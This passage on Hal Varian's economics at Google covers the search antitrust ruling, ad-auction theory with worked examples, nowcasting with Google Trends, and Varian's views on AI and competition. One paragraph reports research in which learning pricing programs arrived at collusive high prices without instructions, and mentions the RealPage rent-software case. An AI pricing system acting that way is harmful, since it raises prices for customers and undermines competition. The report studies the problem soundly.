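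The government instead concentrated on defaults, the search engines preselected on a phone or browser. MLex's *Google banked on 'habit' and 'power of default' to get users addicted* describes testimony by Antonio Rangel, a behavioral economist at the California Institute of Technology, that defaults have a "sizeable and robust" effect on what people use. The effect is stronger when a setting is harder to change. Searchers may therefore stay with Google because they never think about leaving, even though switching would take almost no effort. The Justice Department said Google paid more than $10 billion a year to be the default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Domination of Web Search Began With Plan to Check Rivals*. Payments that large suggest that defaults do affect which search engine people use.

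Google argued that its rivals could bid for these contracts too. This resembles the point in *Information Rules* about competition before lock-in, but here the money goes to Apple and other distributors, who may or may not pass it on to the people who search. The bidding may also be lopsided, as the government's economist, Michael Whinston, testified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dominant search engine earns $10 billion a year while it holds every default and would earn $4 billion if it lost them to a rival. It can afford to bid up to $6 billion. If the rival would earn only $3 billion in the more competitive market that resulted, it can't match that bid. Whinston added that the contracts were all or nothing. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that specializes in privacy, might have won the default for private browsing alone, but it had little chance of outbidding Google for every search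 on an Apple device.

Google's main answer was that people used its search engine because it was better. Its lawyer, John Schmidtlein, said of Microsoft that "at every critical juncture, they were beaten in the market" (Fortune, 2023). Varian had told Cowen much the same about Google's early years, saying that anyone who compared results could see at once that Google's were better. In its appeal brief, Google argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). But a company with the best product can also sign contracts that prevent others from catching up.

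On August 5, 2024, the court held that Google unlawfully monopolized the markets for general search services and for the text ads that appear with search results. It thus accepted that a free service can have a market of its own. The ruling rested on Google's exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024).

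In September 2025 the court declined to break Google up and let it keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, considered these remedies too mild for the offense. The government has appealed the remedies, and Google has appealed the verdict. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

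## Ad auctions, data and AI at Google

Google sells the ads beside its search results by auction and runs a new auction for every search. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) reports that auctions of this kind brought in over 98 percent of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005. Google was already using the design when Varian arrived, although some press accounts credit him with it. *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) dates the design to the fall of 2001 and the launch to February 2002, three months before Varian started consulting, and names the engineer Eric Veach as the main architect. Other accounts usually add Salar Kamangar, an early Google employee. Varian worked out why the auction behaved as it did and what its prices revealed about advertisers.

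### The generalized second-price auction

GoTo, later Overture, had auctioned search ads since 1997. Its advertisers paid the full amount they had bid each time someone clicked their ad, which made prices unstable. Suppose a page has two ad positions, one that gets 100 clicks an hour and one that gets 60, and three advertisers expect to make $10, $6 and $2 per click.

The $2 advertiser will bid up to $2, so the $6 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a position. The $10 advertiser bids $2.02 for the top one, the $6 advertiser bids $2.03, and so on. At about $3.60, the $6 advertiser would earn more by giving up the top position and going back to $2.01. The $10 advertiser then drops to $2.02, and the bids start rising again. Edelman and colleagues point out that this cycle rewards whoever has the fastest bidding software.

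In a generalized second-price auction, each winner pays per click the amount bid by the advertiser ranked just below it. An advertiser can no longer lower its price by lowering its bid unless it also drops in rank, so it has much less reason to keep adjusting its bid.

Advertisers still have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. If all three bid their true values, the $10 advertiser gets the top position at $6 a click and earns $400 an hour. If it bid $5 instead, it would get the second position at $2 a click and earn $480.

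### "Position Auctions"

What prices will advertisers settle on, then? Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, which came out in a journal in 2007, looked for prices at which no advertiser would prefer another position at the price its occupant pays. If an advertiser in position s values a click at v, pays p<sub>s</sub> per click and gets x<sub>s</sub> clicks, then for every other position t:

(v − p<sub>s</sub>)x<sub>s</sub> ≥ (v − p<sub>t</sub>)x<sub>t</sub>

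This is a revealed-preference condition, and Varian told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that his own 1982 paper on demand had inspired it. It is slightly stricter than necessary, because an advertiser moving up would have to beat the bid of the one above, not just match the lower price that the one above pays. But the stricter condition makes the problem easy to solve, because an advertiser who doesn't want to move one place up or down won't want to move further either.

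The lowest prices that meet the condition can be worked out from the bottom position up. The $2 advertiser gets no position and has no reason to bid less than $2, so the second position costs $2 a click. The $6 advertiser earns $4 on each of 60 clicks there, or $240. The top position gets 100 clicks, and its price per click, p, must be high enough that the $6 advertiser would earn no more than $240 there. So (6 − p) × 100 can be at most 240, and p must be at least $3.60.

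| Value of a click | Hourly profit at the top ($3.60 a click) | Hourly profit in second place ($2 a click) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $640 | $480 |
| $6 | $240 | $240 |
| $2 | –$160 | $0 |

At these prices, the $6 advertiser is indifferent between the two positions, the $10 advertiser prefers the top one, and the $2 advertiser gains nothing from either. Google collects $480 an hour.

Higher prices can also satisfy the condition, up to $7.60 and $6 in this example. Those prices would bring in $1,120, but the $2 advertiser would have to bid $6 for something worth $2 to it. Varian expected prices nearer the low end. He reasoned that advertisers might bid as much as they could without being worse off if they unexpectedly moved up and had to pay their full bid. For the $6 advertiser, that bid is $3.60. He offered this only as a reasonable way to bid and did not prove that people bid this way.

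Edelman and colleagues independently found the same equilibrium and gave a different argument for the low prices. They modeled an auction in which a clock shows a rising price and advertisers drop out one at a time. This auction has only one equilibrium of the kind they considered, and advertisers pay the lowest prices in it.

These prices also match those of an older design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which winners pay for the harm they do to other bidders. Without the $10 advertiser, the $6 one would move up and gain 40 clicks worth $240, and the $2 one would get 60 clicks worth $120. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $360 for its 100 clicks, or $3.60 each. In a VCG auction, however, advertisers can do no better than bid what a click is worth to them.

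Edelman and colleagues called their equilibrium "locally envy-free." Varian had thus returned to the subject of his thesis after three decades. In the auction, though, the absence of envy only predicts where bids will settle and does not show whether the prices are fair.

### Ad quality and the evidence

Google ranks ads by multiplying each bid by a measure of the ad's quality, which at first was just an estimate of how often people would click on it. If one advertiser bids $4 with a quality of 1 and another bids $3 with a quality of 2, their scores are 4 and 6, so the lower bid wins. The winner pays the least that would keep its place, which is $2, since $2 times 2 equals the other's score of 4.

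This makes sense because Google earns money only when someone clicks. If the better ad draws 200 clicks in the top position at $2 a click, Google earns $400 there. Ranking by bid would have put the $4 advertiser on top, where 100 clicks at $3 each would have earned $300. Google later added the relevance of an ad's text and the quality of the advertiser's web page to the measure, which made it harder for advertisers to know why they ranked where they did.

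Only an advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but others can estimate that value from prices. In the earlier example, the second position's 60 clicks cost $2 each, and the top position brings 40 more clicks for an extra $240, or $6 each. An advertiser that buys the top position must therefore value a click at $6 or more, and one that stops at the second must value it at between $2 and $6. Extra clicks should cost more higher up the page, because otherwise some advertiser would be passing up cheaper clicks to buy more expensive ones.

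Varian tested the theory on 2,425 Google auctions from one day, each with at least five ads. He calculated how much Google's quality measures would have to change for the prices in each auction to fit the theory, and the average was 5.8 percent. The fit is good, but the test is fairly lenient. It adjusts the quality measures, which are the numbers advertisers find hardest to observe, and it can only check the pattern of prices, because only the advertisers know what a click is worth to them.

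For one keyword that Varian showed in detail, advertisers paid about fifty cents each for clicks worth around a dollar. In *Online Ad Auctions*, Varian (2008) estimated that online ads in general were worth 2 to 2.3 times what advertisers spent on them.

### The auction Google nearly adopted

A few months after the launch, Veach devised an auction in which advertisers would do best to bid honestly. He showed it to Varian, who immediately recognized it as a VCG auction. Google seriously considered switching in the summer of 2002 but shelved the idea. The existing auction was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention, and the new one was harder to explain. Advertisers would also have had to raise their bids for Google to collect the same money. In the example, the $6 advertiser would have had to raise its bid from $3.60 to $6.

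In 2012 Google returned to the idea of using a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, this time for the ads it places on other companies' web pages. By then Google was changing the layout of ads as well as their order. One highly relevant ad, enlarged and shown alone, could draw more clicks than a block of four, and Varian and Harris report that VCG made it much easier to decide when to do this and what to charge. Under VCG, advertisers who bid honestly also don't have to change their bids when the layout changes. Google launched a version close to pure VCG late that year.

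In 2019 Google was moving in the opposite direction, switching its display ads to an auction in which winners pay their own bids. Varian told Cowen that the aim was to put all ad sellers on an equal footing, because people worried that whoever saw the other prices last had an advantage. He thought this worry was unfounded.

### Predicting the present

Google's search data gave Varian a second research subject. Governments publish most economic figures weeks after the fact, while Google can count searches as they happen. In a company blog post, *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Varian and Choi (2009) suggested that searches about car shopping in early March might help estimate March car sales, which the government would not report until mid-April. Estimating a current figure before the official number comes out is called nowcasting.

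In the fuller study, *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2012), Choi and Varian first predicted each month's car sales from sales in the previous month and in the same month a year earlier. They then added search volume for two categories, "trucks and SUVs" and "car insurance". To make the test realistic, they estimated each month's figure using only data that would have been available at the time.

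| Figure predicted | Average error without searches | Average error with searches |
|---|---|---|
| US car and parts sales | 6.34% | 5.66% |
| The same, during the 2007–2009 recession | 8.86% | 6.96% |
| US unemployment claims | 3.37% | 3.68% |
| The same, during the recession | 3.98% | 3.44% |
| Australian consumer confidence | 3.63% | 3.29% |

Choi and Varian concluded that search data tended to improve such models by 5 to 20 percent. That range excludes unemployment claims, where adding search data made the error about 9 percent larger over the whole period. They reported a loss of 5.95 percent, which doesn't match their figures. Search data helped most when the economy changed direction. This is probably its best use, since a model based only on past data does well enough when little is changing.

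The choice of search categories is a weaker point. A statistical procedure picked "Crime & Justice" as a predictor of Australian consumer confidence, and Choi and Varian admitted that they could not explain the link or know whether it would last. Among some 250 categories, a few will follow almost any economic series by chance.

Google calculates the Google Trends index from a sample of searches, so the same request can give different numbers on different days. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, warned that researchers could therefore reach arbitrary conclusions. The economist Simon van Norden complained that nobody could reproduce the unemployment data. Varian replied in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* that sampling was one of at least three reasons the numbers had changed. Averaging several samples would reduce this variation.

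*Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches* (2016) found that searches improved forecasts of US unemployment only modestly, for short periods and at some times more than others. Economists have continued to use them in this limited way. In 2025 the Chicago Fed included a Google Trends index among ten series on the labor market. In *Nowcasting with Google Trends* (2023), Varian looked back on a paper with more than 3,000 citations and described newer tools he had built with his colleague Steve Scott.

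### Four uses of recorded transactions

Nowcasting was one example of a broader use of computer records. In a 2010 lecture, *Computer Mediated Transactions*, Varian observed that most purchases now went through a computer that recorded them. He described four uses for these records. Companies could analyze the data, tailor products to each customer, and run experiments continually to see what worked. They could also write contracts that had once been impossible to enforce. Film studios, for example, began taking a share of video rental income because the shops' computers could count the rentals.

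Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, built much of her 2015 essay *Big Other* around these four uses and returned to them in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She saw them as a justification for surveillance. In her view, companies take the data without any real agreement, experiment on people who don't know it, and offer personalized services that draw out still more data. She objected particularly to Varian's example of a car loan, in which the lender can have the car's monitoring system stop it from starting if the borrower stops paying. Zuboff argued that this puts a machine in place of the trust and judgment in an ordinary contract.

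Cheap repossession makes lenders willing to lend to people they would otherwise turn down. An economist could point to this real benefit, but it doesn't address her point about judgment. A borrower who has missed a payment because of a bank's mistake, or who needs the car to get to a hospital, wants someone to hear the explanation before the lender shuts off the engine.

Varian defended Google's approach to privacy by telling Cowen that people who disliked the default settings could change them. They could view the interests that Google used to select their ads, edit the list or opt out. Cowen replied that these were mostly yes-or-no choices and that no market in privacy existed, and Varian agreed.

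The defense is weaker than it looks because people tend to keep default settings, as the government argued in the antitrust trial. The settings he listed also affect how Google uses data for advertising more than whether it collects the data. Still, they give people who care about this more control than Zuboff's account would suggest.

### What Varian expected from AI

Varian and Shapiro began a paper on how AI would affect competition, but Shapiro became too busy to continue. *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (Varian 2019), which first circulated in 2018, mostly argued against the fear that AI would favor whichever company had the most data.

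His first reason was diminishing returns. A program that learns to recognize dog breeds gets better with more pictures, but each extra picture helps less. He added that error rates in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, had fallen for years while the amount of training data stayed the same. This shows that better methods matter, but because the amount of data never changed, the results can't show what more data would do. A decade earlier, Varian had stressed the value of data in a company post, *Why data matters*, writing that "better data makes for better science" and explaining how new data had advanced search (Varian, 2008).

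The two positions are compatible, but diminishing returns don't help a small rival as much as Varian implied. If the first million searches improve a search engine more than the next million, a rival without them lacks the most valuable data. In September 2025 the court in the search case ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, an order that makes sense only if the data would still help them.

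Varian also argued that people should ask who has access to data rather than who owns it, because many people can use the same data at once, unlike a barrel of oil. He gave the example of a self-driving car crash, from which insurers, manufacturers and safety investigators could all learn. The Yale economist Judith Chevalier, commenting on Varian's chapter, replied that exclusive ownership could still give an established company an almost unbeatable advantage. European law has since moved toward access. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets users of connected products, including cars, obtain the data those products generate and pass them to other companies.

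Varian expected AI to help small firms. An independent oil-change shop could never afford to write software that recognized license plates and greeted returning customers by name, but it could rent an app that did. Cloud companies were already selling image recognition for about a tenth of a cent per picture. His prediction has held up well for firms that use AI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. But few companies could match the spending on building the most advanced systems. That same month, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years.

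The fourth subject was collusion between pricing programs. If one of two gas stations cuts its price and the other matches it before any driver notices, neither gains customers and both earn less. They soon learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. Programs can react faster than any station owner. Varian told Cowen that collusion becomes harder with more sellers, especially if customers have their own software looking for the lowest price. In a 2020 article, Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers and found that simple learning programs arrived at high prices without instructions to collude. Adding a third and fourth seller weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

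Having many sellers protects customers even less when the sellers all use the same pricing program. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, of helping them keep rents up. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would limit the software's use of landlords' private data.

### Jobs, and the economists AI companies hire

Varian was less worried about automation's effect on jobs than many people in technology. In a 2020 column, *Automation versus procreation*, he argued that rich countries would have fewer workers as the baby boomers retired, and that this would matter more than the jobs lost to machines. Retired people stop working but keep buying things. In an economy with 100 workers and 100 jobs, if retirement cuts the workers to 90 and automation cuts the jobs to 92, employers will be two workers short.

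But if automation cuts the jobs to 75, 15 people will be out of work. The number of workers is fairly easy to forecast, since everyone who will be working in fifteen years has already been born, but the number of jobs is hard to forecast, and the argument depends on automation staying slow. A shortage in one occupation also does little to help people who lose jobs in another, such as an accountant laid off at fifty when the openings are for nurses.

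AI companies are now hiring economists to study this question. Google and Anthropic recruited three prominent professors in the months after May 2026, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google, and Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic. All three are on leave from their universities. They gain better pay and access to data and computing power that no university has.

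Critics worry about what such economists will be free to publish. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so readers can't check his claim. Stephen Casper of Harvard saw a problem even among researchers who stay at universities, since many hope to work at an AI company later. Anthropic's Jack Clark answered that the company publishes its findings even when they reflect badly on AI.

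Working at Google had already let Varian test auction theory on 2,425 of the company's auctions, which no outsider could have done. But the data were proprietary, so he removed the numbers from the axes of his graphs, and he thanked a Google executive, Jonathan Rosenberg, for allowing him to publish the results.
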